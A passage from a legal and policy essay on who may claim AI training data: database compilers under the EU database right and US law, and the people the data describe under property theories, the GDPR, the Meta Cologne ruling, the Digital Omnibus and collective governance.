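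Scaria argues that if training is lawful, the licence is a tax on AI developers. He would rather call it a tax and distribute the money more widely than copyright does. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) welcomes the move from permission for training to payment on deployment, but also objects that only right holders would benefit. The photographer could register the portrait and collect his share, while the baker in it would receive nothing.

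## The case for those who compile databases

The directory would probably get nothing from the Indian levy, because an alphabetical list of opening hours has no copyright to register. Yet its staff checked 40,000 entries, and a rival could copy them all in an afternoon. Compilers argue that few firms will pay for such work if everyone else can take the result for free. In *Feist*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to use copyright to solve this problem. Five years later, the European Union created a separate right to address it.

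Copyright is poorly suited to protecting the most useful databases. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, explained in his opinion in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021) that people want a database to be complete and to follow an obvious order, such as alphabetical or chronological, which leaves little room for the originality that copyright requires. A reliable list of every bakery in a country will therefore usually not qualify for copyright, though a critic's list of ten favourites may.

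### Two layers of protection

The current text of the EU's 1996 Database Directive, EUR-Lex's *Directive 96/9/EC* (2019), defines a database as a systematically arranged collection of independent items that people can access individually. A database can qualify for copyright, the database right, both or neither.

**Copyright** covers a database if the selection or arrangement of its contents is the author's own intellectual creation. It protects only that selection or arrangement, generally until 70 years after the author's death. A rival who copied the critic's choice of bakeries might infringe it, but anyone could reuse one bakery's address.

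The database right is the closest thing in current law to ownership of a body of facts. It goes to a maker who can show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the database's contents. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, which excludes subcontractors. If a directory publisher hires a call centre to check opening hours, the publisher holds the right. It can sell or license the right, and enforce it against people it has no contract with.

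The right covers extraction and re-utilisation. Extraction means transferring all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium, permanently or temporarily. Re-utilisation means making all or a substantial part available to the public. A developer who downloads the whole directory to its own server extracts the contents, and if it then posts the copy online, it also re-utilises them. A compiler who puts the database on a public website does not waive the right.

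A part of a database can be substantial by quantity or by quality. Quantity is the share of the whole database taken, while quality depends on how much the maker invested in that part. If a rival copies 2,000 of the directory's 40,000 entries, it takes only 5%. A court could still find that part substantial if those businesses change their hours so often that they use up half the directory's checking budget.

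Lawful users of a public database may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract cannot remove this freedom. But they may not do so repeatedly and systematically if this unreasonably harms the maker or conflicts with normal exploitation of the database. This limit is meant to stop someone from rebuilding the database piece by piece. A crawler that took 110 new entries a day would copy the whole directory within a year.

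The right expires fifteen years after the start of the year following the database's completion. If the database is first published within that term, the fifteen years are counted from the start of the year following publication instead. A directory completed and published in 2020 would be protected until the start of 2036. But a substantial new investment gives the resulting database a fresh term, so a directory whose staff keep rechecking it may never lose protection.

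The EU database right protects only makers with a sufficient connection to the EU. A company must be formed under a member state's law and have its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. A company with only its registered office there must also have a genuine, continuing link to a member state's economy. A directory publisher based only in Chicago therefore does not have this right.

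### Finding facts and creating them

The British Horseracing Board, which organised racing in Britain, kept a database of races and horses that cost £4 million a year to assemble, according to the case summary *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*. The Board sued the bookmaker William Hill after it displayed a tiny part of this information on its betting site. William Hill had got the data from newspapers and from a subscription service that drew on the Board's database.

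The EU's Court of Justice heard the case alongside three about football. The organisers of the top English and Scottish leagues drew up fixture lists of about 2,000 matches a season, and betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece used them without a licence. In November 2004 the database makers lost all four cases. According to the European Court of Justice's press release on the four judgments (2004), investment in obtaining data means resources spent on finding and collecting existing materials, not on creating them.

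The leagues did not have to find the fixtures, because they decided who would play whom. The Board likewise chose the date, time and place of each race and the horses that would run. It also checked the identity of horses, owners and jockeys, but the Court treated these checks as part of creating the lists. William Hill had therefore not taken a substantial part of the database, and the data it took each day could never add up to one. SCL's *Court of Appeal Cuts Back the Legal Protection for Databases* describes how the English Court of Appeal then applied the ruling against the Board.

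The distinction makes practical sense. A rival publisher can ring the bakers and compile its own directory, but nobody can learn of a fixture before the league announces it. A database right in fixtures would have given the leagues control of the only source. The leagues also had to draw up the lists anyway to play the matches.

The line between collecting data and creating it is harder to draw for training data. If a company gathers 100,000 existing X-rays from hospitals, the cost of finding and collecting them should count towards the database right. If it then pays radiologists to write a diagnosis for each one, the diagnoses look like new data and the payments look like spending on creation, which does not count. Paying a second radiologist to check the finished labels might count as verification, but a court could treat that as part of creation too, as the Court of Justice did with the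 British Horseracing Board's checks. The labels may be the most expensive part of the dataset, and unlike sports fixtures they would not exist unless somebody paid for them. The compilers' argument about incentives is strongest for the labels, but the database right may not protect that investment.

Sensor readings raised a similar doubt, since a company could say that its machines had collected them from the world. The Data Act settles the point for connected products, which it defines as items that collect or generate data about their use or environment and can communicate it (EU Law Analysis, 2024). The definition excludes items whose main function is to store, process or transmit data. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product (EUR-Lex). For example, a manufacturer of internet-connected ovens cannot claim the right in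 temperature readings from ten thousand bakeries. According to Recital 112, manufacturers might otherwise use the right to obstruct users who want their data (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 43 Data Act*). Article 43 does not specify how the right applies to a database that mixes oven readings with facts gathered by hand.

### A contract can do more than the right

The airline Ryanair made visitors to its website tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction of data for commercial purposes without a written licence. PR Aviation, a price comparison site, collected Ryanair's flight data automatically and charged customers a commission on bookings. Dutch courts concluded that the dataset was not original, and an appeal court found that Ryanair had not shown a substantial investment in it. PR Aviation also argued that the contract was unenforceable because the directive guarantees lawful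 users certain freedoms.

In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU held that these guarantees apply only to databases the directive protects. Ryanair's database had no such protection, so the directive did not stop Ryanair from restricting its use by contract, though national law still could.

Oddly, under this ruling the maker of an unprotected database can forbid lawful users by contract to take insubstantial parts of it, but the maker of a protected one cannot. PR Aviation argued that this would make protection less attractive. The Court answered that makers of protected databases get exclusive rights automatically, without needing anyone's agreement. That answer is fair up to a point, since Ryanair's terms bind only people who accept them. A crawler that follows links without ticking a box may not have accepted anything, and whether a notice at the foot of a page binds the crawler's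 operator depends on national contract law.

### Harm to the investment

CV-Online ran a Latvian website with a database of job advertisements. A company called Melons ran a search engine that regularly copied such sites to its own server, let users search all of them at once, and linked each result to the original page. CV-Online sued for infringement of its database right.

The Court agreed that Melons was extracting the contents by copying them to its server, and re-utilising them by letting the public search them. But it held that the maker can prohibit these acts only if they harm its investment, meaning that they create a risk that the maker will not recoup the investment through the normal operation of the database. The Court left the Latvian judges to decide whether there was such a risk, and whether CV-Online had made a substantial investment.

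Article 7 of the directive, which creates the right, does not mention this condition. The Court derived it from the purpose of the right and from a recital about acts that cause "significant detriment" to the investment. It also wanted to balance the interests of makers against those of others who need the information, including competitors with new products. A search engine that combines several job sites, for example, saves its users time and encourages competition. Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns* describes the judgment as redefining the database right. Since then, a compiler has had to show more than copying, which weakens the comparison with property, because a landowner can exclude a trespasser who does no damage.

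### Twelve invented flats

A recent Danish case tested these rules against a firm that scraped data. BoligPortal, which describes itself as Denmark's largest rental housing portal, found signs that ReData, a seller of property data, was scraping its listings. BoligPortal published twelve advertisements with fictitious details, much as Rural had planted four false telephone listings. The details soon appeared on ReData's platform. ReData confirmed that it had been collecting eight data points for each listing, including location, rent, number of rooms and energy label.

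In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court granted BoligPortal a preliminary injunction against the scraping and publication of its data. BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData* sets out the court's reasoning. Landlords entered the listing details themselves, so BoligPortal could not rely much on the cost of finding them. But it checked the details automatically against public registers, and its staff telephoned landlords to confirm them. The court also counted money spent on the IT platform, presentation and marketing. The inclusion of marketing is surprising, since advertising a website does not obtain, verify or present its contents.

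The court lacked evidence to say whether ReData had taken a large share of the database by volume, but it found the part taken substantial because of the investment behind it. It also held that ReData had breached good marketing practice by free-riding for several years. It refused to order ReData to delete the data because the case concerned only a preliminary injunction, as HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court)* notes.

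ReData had also relied on the text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis unless the right holder has opted out. BoligPortal's privacy policy, linked at the foot of its pages, prohibited mining and scraping. ReData said the prohibition should have been in the site's robots.txt file. BoligPortal replied that it wanted search engines to index its site, and that it would have needed to know a scraper's name to exclude only that scraper. The court accepted the policy as a valid opt-out because its text was in HTML, which software can read.

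The Danish Eastern High Court disagreed and lifted the injunction on 12 May 2026. According to HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the court held that a machine must be able to interpret an opt-out, so that ordinary scraping software recognises it and leaves the content alone, and that a sentence in a privacy policy did not meet this standard. HLC lists a further appeal as pending. The lower court's findings on investment and on the substantial part are useful illustrations but weak precedents, because they came from a provisional ruling that no longer has effect.

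### Is crawling for training an extraction?

Copying a whole database to train a model easily fits the definition of extraction, which covers any transfer to another medium, even a temporary one. The Court of Justice applied that definition to Melons's copies. Copying the files again to fast storage, as developers do before training, looks like another transfer. The developer's purpose makes no difference at this stage.

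Purpose matters more to the test of harm. Melons let jobseekers search CV-Online's contents without starting from the CV-Online website, and a chatbot that answers questions about vacancies could pose a similar threat. A model that learned only the usual style of job advertisements would not draw jobseekers away from CV-Online. A compiler could reply that the developer would otherwise have bought a licence, so the lost fee is a harm. That argument is circular unless compilers already earn money from training licences, because the developer owes a fee only if the right covers training. Where compilers sell such licences, copying without one threatens existing income, and the argument is much stronger.

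Another difficulty is that an enormous web crawl may infringe nobody's database right. It may save a few hundred pages from each of millions of sites, which could be an insubstantial part of each database it copies from. A developer who deliberately downloads one complete, carefully checked database runs a far greater risk of infringing.

The text and data mining exception then removes much of the protection that remains. It applies to the database right as well as to copyright, so a developer with lawful access may extract a substantial part of a database for mining unless the maker has opted out. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* reports that in December 2025 Hamburg's Higher Regional Court held, in a photographer's copyright case, that the mining exceptions also apply to training AI models, and that the photographer has appealed. But the exception covers only extraction and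 reproduction, not re-utilisation, so a developer who mines the directory on its own servers may be safe but needs another defence to publish the resulting dataset.

Few courts have applied the database right to AI. Dutch media companies invoked it in a claim over AI-generated summaries, but an Amsterdam court ruled against them in 2024, relying on exceptions that included text and data mining. Getty Images also invoked it in London against the developer of an image generator, but dropped that claim before judgment.

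### What American compilers use instead

The United States has no database right, and no treaty requires one. Boiko (2026), in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union*, explains that international agreements protect compilations only through copyright, and only if their selection or arrangement is creative enough. American compilers whose databases fail that test have to combine several weaker tools.

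Database compilers usually rely on contracts to protect their data. ProCD spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database and sold it on CD-ROM, although the Supreme Court had decided in 1991 that such listings were free to copy. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer edition, ignored a licence that prohibited commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook stressed that the licence did not create property rights in the listings, since it would not bind a person who found the disk in the street. That limit is tolerable for compilers who sell to known customers, but it is a serious weakness for anyone whose data are on the open web.

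Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It suits a private collection of labelled scans much better than a public directory, but it may still help a compiler who shows the public only a little at a time. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), another appeals court considered a database of insurance quotes that anyone could query for free. It held that using a bot to take millions of quotes could be improper even though each quote was publicly available.

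Compilers also limit access with passwords, paywalls and caps on how many pages a visitor can load. These measures stop some scrapers and can strengthen a legal claim. They help less when the pages are open to everyone. An appeals court ruled in 2022, at a preliminary stage, that hiQ Labs probably did not break federal hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

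If a customer leaks the database, an American compiler usually has a good claim against the customer but an uncertain one against anyone else, while a European compiler can sue whoever extracts or republishes it.

### Licences on machine learning datasets

Compilers of machine learning datasets often publish them with a licence, which developers tend to treat as permission to train. The licence can grant only rights that the compiler holds. The database right under the directive does not affect any rights in the contents, so a maker's licence for a collection of photographs does not cover the photographs themselves. The licence on CommonPool has the same limit. In the United States, a licence for a list of unprotected facts may be only a contract with whoever accepts it.

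The licence label may also be wrong. The original terms can disappear when developers repackage datasets, combine them and upload them to hosting sites. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) and found that popular hosting sites omitted licence information more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A developer who wants to rely on a licence therefore has to trace the dataset back to its sources and check who granted which permissions.

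### The directory's claim, step by step

Suppose the directory is based in Lyon and a commercial developer has copied it to train a model.

1. **Is it a database?** Yes. Each entry makes sense by itself, and users can look it up separately.

2. **Does copyright protect its structure?** Almost certainly not, since it lists every business it can find in alphabetical order.

3. **Is the investment substantial and of the right kind?** Probably. The bakers set their opening hours and the directory gathered and checked them, so its spending went on existing facts. If businesses typed in their own entries, as BoligPortal's landlords did, the directory would have to rely mainly on verification. Money it spent commissioning new portraits would probably not count.

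4. **Is the right still in force?** Yes, if the last substantial investment was recent enough.

5. **Did the developer take a substantial part?** If it copied all 40,000 entries, yes. If it copied only the baker's page, no.

6. **Did the copying threaten the directory's investment?** An image generator trained on the portraits poses little threat. An assistant that tells people when the bakery opens could take away the visitors who bring in the directory's advertising income.

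7. **Does the mining exception apply?** If the directory's only objection was a sentence in its website terms, the Danish and Hamburg appeal rulings suggest that the developer could rely on the exception. If the directory used a signal that crawlers recognise and obey, it could not.

The directory's best case is therefore against a developer who ignored a machine-readable opt-out, copied everything and launched a competing service. In Britain, a compiler of similar facts recently won against a more conventional defendant. In *IDDQD Limited v Codeberry Limited & Anor* (2025), Judge Hacon of the High Court found infringement of database rights and copyright in postal address databases. Royal Mail's Postcode Address File, like the directory, is valuable because it is complete and up to date. It costs about £3 million a year to run, and 50,000 businesses license it, according to the lawyer Quinn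 Liang in *Addressing database rights*. Royal Mail, though, already had thousands of paying customers, which makes harm much easier to show.

### Has the right produced more databases?

The EU introduced the database right to stimulate investment in databases, so it should have led to more of them. The European Commission checked in 2005, using the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue. The number of entries from EU countries rose from 3,092 in 1998 to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right's effect on production was unproven. A second evaluation in 2018 again found no evidence that the right had been fully effective in stimulating investment.

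The catalogue is a rough measure. It counts a huge legal database and a small trade list as one entry each, and the technology crash after 2000 would have reduced the number of new databases under any law. Nobody knows how many databases Europe would have had without the right. The American comparison is more informative, because North American producers increased their share of the catalogue between 2002 and 2004 without the right. But they also had a large single-language market and more investment capital, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law.

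European database makers told the Commission in 2005 that they valued the EU's database right, and it stayed in force, but Sganga (2023) calls it the most challenged provision of the directive. Boiko writes that database makers have hardly organised to license their rights collectively, and that developers regularly train AI on databases while paying the makers little or nothing. If so, the right has done little to reward compilers for AI training, the use that now creates the most demand for their work.

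This record gives the United States little reason to copy the European database right. The evidence is too weak to prove that the right failed, however, and repealing it would disrupt businesses that rely on it. American compilers who want a similar right can still argue, as creators do, that it is unfair for others to profit from their work, but they cannot cite Europe as evidence that it would lead to more databases.

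## The case for the people and communities the data describes

The baker has no copyright in her portrait, invested nothing in the directory and would receive nothing from India's proposed levy. Her claim rests on the picture and its caption being about her. Since the 1990s, some lawyers and economists have wanted to strengthen claims like hers by giving people ownership of data about them. Others prefer rights that people cannot sell, or decisions that communities make together. These proposals differ in who could consent to training, what they would be agreeing to, and whether they could undo the choice after a developer had trained a model.

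### Owning the data about yourself

One argument for ownership is that putting a price on personal data should lead to less intrusion, because companies that pay nothing for data have little reason to limit what they collect. Prins (2006), in *Property and Privacy*, traces this idea to American writers such as Kenneth Laudon. In 1996, Laudon pointed out that courts let celebrities charge for the commercial use of their names and fame, and asked why ordinary people should not have a similar interest in their data.

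In *Privacy as Property* (2002), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that people who care unusually strongly about privacy do better under a property rule than under a liability rule. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must first agree a price with its owner, while under a liability rule they may take it and pay what a court later decides it was worth. An owner who values privacy highly can refuse every offer under the first rule, whereas a court would probably award them something closer to an average sum. Lessig also thought the word "property" itself would help, writing that getting Americans to see a resource as property takes you "90 percent" of the way to protecting it.

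Companies were already treating personal data as an asset. When the online toy retailer Toysmart went bankrupt, it advertised a list of 250,000 customers for sale, although its privacy policy had promised not to disclose their details to third parties. The list was the only valuable asset left for creditors. In 2001, after the US Federal Trade Commission and privacy campaigners objected, a judge ordered a Disney subsidiary to pay $50,000 and Toysmart to destroy the list.

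Later proposals focus on pay. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product they may collect from people who use free services. The paper proposes treating data as labor instead, because AI systems depend on people who post, tag and correct things, and suggests that data workers could form unions. Two of those colleagues, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, call a related plan "data dignity". Under this plan, intermediaries would negotiate payment for their members. In 2023 Lanier suggested that when a model produces something valuable, its operator should trace and reward the people whose contributions most influenced that output.

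As with payments to creators, nobody can calculate each person's share under these plans with much precision. The plans also reward people for producing data rather than for being described in it. The baker stood still for a minute while the photographer worked. A patient whose scan helps train a diagnostic model did no work in the ordinary sense, but has far more at stake than someone who writes restaurant reviews.

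If the baker owned her data, she would consent to its use by selling it. A developer would want the sale to be final, because it would pay little for data it might later have to remove from a finished model. Ownership would therefore strengthen her position before the sale but could leave her with no control over the data afterwards.

### Samuelson, Schwartz and Purtova

Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000) against property rights in personal data. Her main objection was that a buyer can normally resell property to anyone for any purpose, whereas people usually share personal data with one recipient for one purpose. A patient may tell a pharmacy about her illness so that it can avoid dangerous prescriptions, but she would be horrified if it sold the information to her employer. Samuelson also doubted, as Determann later did, that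 anyone needs property rights as an incentive to produce such data.

Paul Schwartz shared many of these worries but still proposed a property right, with limits on its transfer, in *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* (2004). A company that obtained the baker's data for one purpose could pass them on for that purpose but would need her agreement for any other. She could also leave the arrangement and claim damages, and public institutions would police the market. This answers Samuelson's objection, but only by removing much of what makes property attractive to buyers. The resulting system looks much like data protection law, except that people can be paid for their data.

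Another problem is deciding what each person owns. Black (2021), in *Who Owns Your Data?*, points out that data have no equivalent of the boundary between two plots of land. A photograph of the baker serving a customer is about both of them. If each needs the other's consent to sell it, either can block the sale, and if either may sell it alone, neither can keep it private. Black nevertheless sees signs of ownership in California's privacy law, which lets consumers stop businesses from selling their personal information, because we do not talk about selling something unless it is property. This reasoning seems too quick, because a power to stop one kind of transaction is much less than ownership.

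Nadezhda Purtova replied to the critics in *The Illusion of Personal Data as No One's Property* (2015). Like Pistor, she argues that when the law assigns a valuable resource to nobody, it goes to whoever can capture it, which for personal data means the large platforms. She also disputes the claim that personal data are non-rival, because companies compete for the people who keep supplying new records, and a platform that captures them can shut out its rivals.

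The law Prins describes gives Purtova some support. The EU database right can cover a company's collection of personal data. When someone stole personal data, British law at the time treated the company holding the data as the victim, not the person the data described. So even if the law gives the baker no property right, a company may still have something like one.

Purtova's reply is persuasive about who benefits now, but it doesn't show that individual ownership would change the outcome. If people sold their rights in return for services, as Pistor expects, the same companies would hold the data with better legal title. Property is most useful to the baker because it binds strangers, but a right can do that without being for sale. Prins reaches a similar view and prefers letting people see and control how others use their data to giving them ownership of it.

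### How the GDPR applies to training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, gives people rights of this kind. The baker can use them even against a developer she has never dealt with.

The developer needs a legal basis for using her name and face. Consent is one of six, but a developer working from a web archive has no practical way to ask the people in it, so it will usually rely on another, its "legitimate interests". In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how to apply this basis to AI models. The developer has to pass a three-step test.

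A developer must first have a lawful interest that is clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a conversational assistant can qualify, so most developers will easily meet this requirement.

The use of personal data must then be necessary for that interest. It fails this test if the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data. An image generator may need pictures of faces, but it hardly needs a caption identifying one of them as a particular baker in Lyon. The EDPB mentions replacing real names with fake ones as a safeguard, which would remove much of the problem with the caption.

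Finally, the baker's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's interest. Much depends on what she could reasonably expect. The authorities should consider whether the data were public, whether she had any relationship with the developer, where and in what context the data were collected, and whether she knew they were online. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy is not enough to create an expectation. The baker's portrait was public, which helps the developer. But she agreed to appear in a directory so that customers could find her shop, and she has no relationship with the developer.

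A developer that would otherwise fail this step can add safeguards beyond its legal duties. It could wait between collecting the data and training on them, so that people have time to act. It could also let people opt out without giving a reason, or skip websites whose owners object to scraping.

If the developer relies on legitimate interests, the baker has a right to object. She must ordinarily give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the developer can refuse if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override hers. She can also demand erasure in certain cases, including when the developer used her data unlawfully.

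If a person successfully objects before training, the developer must leave her portrait out. After training, the developer can delete the portrait from the dataset, but the model's parameters have already changed. Even if the developer had asked for her consent, withdrawing it would not make the earlier training unlawful. The EDPB says that authorities can order a developer to erase part of a dataset it used unlawfully or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. They may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, so her rights over the finished model depend on whether it holds personal data.

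In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. But a regulator that ordered the deletion of a general model trained on billions of images on behalf of one person would struggle to show that the order was proportionate.

### Meta and the Cologne court

The most prominent European ruling on these questions concerns social media posts. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts of adults who use Facebook and Instagram in Europe. *Urgent decision*, from heise online, reports that a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta planned to start.

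Meta relied on its legitimate interest, which Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as an economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product. The court accepted this and held that Meta could train on the posts "even without the consent of those affected", according to The Express Tribune's *Germany backs Meta's plans for AI data usage* (2025). It also accepted that Meta needed large volumes of data.

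BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* describes how the judges weighed the interests. They thought disclosing the posts created no risk of additional harm because the posts were already public. They acknowledged that the AI models themselves posed some risks, but noted that Meta removed identifying details from the training data and that users could keep their posts out by making them private or objecting.

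The court's treatment of expectations is the weakest part of its reasoning. It held that users could expect AI training at least from 10 June 2024, when Meta announced an earlier version of the plan. It could not establish that expectation for older posts, but it still let Meta use them. A user who posted a picture of a sick child in 2012 therefore had the same protection as one who posted it after the announcement. The ruling also lets a company create the expectation by announcing its plans, which is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's view that informing people is not enough by itself to create one.

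The decision is a limited precedent because the court gave it in summary proceedings, and it is final only for that expedited case, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that it also allows training on health information and other sensitive details that users share. The ways to keep data out of Meta's training work best for account holders. If a customer posts a photo of the baker, the baker cannot make the post private.

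### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon write something close to the Cologne result into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new Article 88 bis in the Council's version would expressly allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. People would keep the right to object, whatever legal basis the company used. Training data could include sensitive information, such as health data, only incidentally. A company that found such information would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and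 away from third parties.

According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had opposed the plan. Part of it survives in another new article, under which data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them. A developer that buys coded patient records might therefore not have to follow the GDPR for those records, but the hospital that sold them still would.

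noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the Austrian privacy group that Max Schrems founded, calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb reads Article 88 bis as an automatic assumption that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights. Cornelißen reads it differently. The article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests, and that rule includes the balancing test, so the test would remain. On this reading the baker could still argue that she had no reason to expect a stranger to train on her face. On noyb's, she would be left with little more than her right to object, and she could use that only if she knew about the training.

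Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters. Germany thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly, an objection that had little to do with people like the baker. It had earlier proposed exempting some businesses, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real data, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

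None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. Of its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. On 19 November 2026, a year after the proposal, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions and academics was still urging legislators to change course (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

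### Public information in the wrong place

The Cologne court's assumption that public posts can do no further harm conflicts with "contextual integrity", an influential theory of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people care more about information moving in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it than about secrecy.

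Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality, consent or sale. A change in any of these can breach the norms of the setting, even if the information was already public. Patients expect their doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist, but would object if the doctor told their landlord.

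The baker's directory shows her name, face and opening hours to people looking for bread, on the understanding that they may visit the shop. After a model is trained on the listing, anyone who types a prompt could receive an invented picture of her in a setting she never chose. Her opening hours could appear almost anywhere without troubling her. Nissenbaum's theory explains this difference much better than a rule that treats everything on a public page alike. It also explains what went wrong for the person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B.

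A breach is only a reason to look more closely, because Nissenbaum allows a new flow of data if it serves the setting's values and purposes better than the old one. Patients might accept a hospital using their scans to train a tool that finds tumours earlier, but not an insurer using them to set premiums.

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, released in 2019, is a good test of the theory. To make face recognition fairer across skin tones and ages, IBM took about a million Creative Commons-licensed photos from the picture-sharing site Flickr and added measurements of the faces. The photographers had licensed their pictures for reuse, but the people in them had posed for friends or at weddings, and IBM had not asked for their consent. NBC News found that getting a photo removed was almost impossible, partly because IBM had not published a list of the photos it used.

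The main objection to contextual integrity is that new technologies arrive before any norms exist for them. People who sat for portraits in 2012, for example, had no view about image generators. Norms also change with practice, so a company that ignores them for long enough may end up with new ones in its favour. Some old norms should also be dropped. The theory therefore raises good questions, but a court or regulator has to answer them. The EDPB's list of factors already brings some of the theory into the GDPR, because it includes where and in what context the data was collected.

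Consent plays a smaller part here than in the GDPR or in a market, because it is only one of the terms on which information can move. General-purpose models also make consent harder. The same model serves hospitals, advertisers and schoolchildren, so a developer asking for the baker's consent can't tell her in which setting her picture will end up.

### When your data describe other people

The proposals discussed so far mostly treat the baker's data as a matter between her and whoever uses it. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that this misses the main reason companies collect data, which is to learn about groups and apply what they learn from one person to others.

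Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) trained a model to predict personal traits from Facebook "likes" alone, using data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their likes and answered questionnaires about themselves. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, the model identified which was which 88% of the time. Given a Democrat and a Republican, it was right 85% of the time. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but anyone with the model could apply it to people who had never heard of the study, and a refusal by any one of those people would not have changed the model.

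Data about one person can reveal a lot about a relative. Suppose two sisters' scores on a health measure follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8. If a company learns the first sister's score exactly, its uncertainty about the second sister's score, measured as variance, falls by 64% (0.8²), even though she told the company nothing.

This also undermines the case for selling data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a data market. When other people's data already reveal much of what a company wants to know about you, your own data are worth less to it, and refusing to sell protects less of your privacy. People then sell at low prices even if they value privacy highly. Low prices are therefore poor evidence that people do not care about privacy, and paying each person for their data would not fix the problem.

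Viljoen calls the tie between a person and a data collector a vertical relation, and the ties between people grouped together by the data horizontal relations. She imagines a company that trains a model on a picture of one man's tattoo. The authorities then use the model to detain a stranger with a similar tattoo. The first man may have consented freely and even received a fee, but the stranger is harmed by a decision in which they had no part.

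Viljoen concludes that neither individual ownership nor individual rights can settle such conflicts, and that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate. Her argument can also support collecting more data. For example, a public body might be justified in gathering every household's water use during a drought, even from people who would rather not share that information.

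Viljoen is right that individual consent cannot protect people who were never asked, but that is not a reason to abolish the individual veto. Most voters may see no harm in a face recognition system that a minority has good reason to fear, and a person with a rare disease may be easy to identify in a dataset that the majority approved. A sensible arrangement would let the public forbid some uses and leave individuals the right to object to the rest. The public would have to decide before training, because a collective decision is no easier to undo afterward than an individual one.

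### Indigenous data sovereignty

Some communities already claim authority over data about them, partly because researchers have a long history of taking information from Indigenous peoples and giving little back. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers, expecting a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestry. The ancestry research challenged the tribe's own account of its origins, so it affected members who had never given blood. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the samples.

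The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, published its CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to the older FAIR principles for scientific data, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds that the people the data describe should have a say in where the data go and should benefit from them. The CARE principles are not law, so they bind only those who adopt them or whose funders require it.

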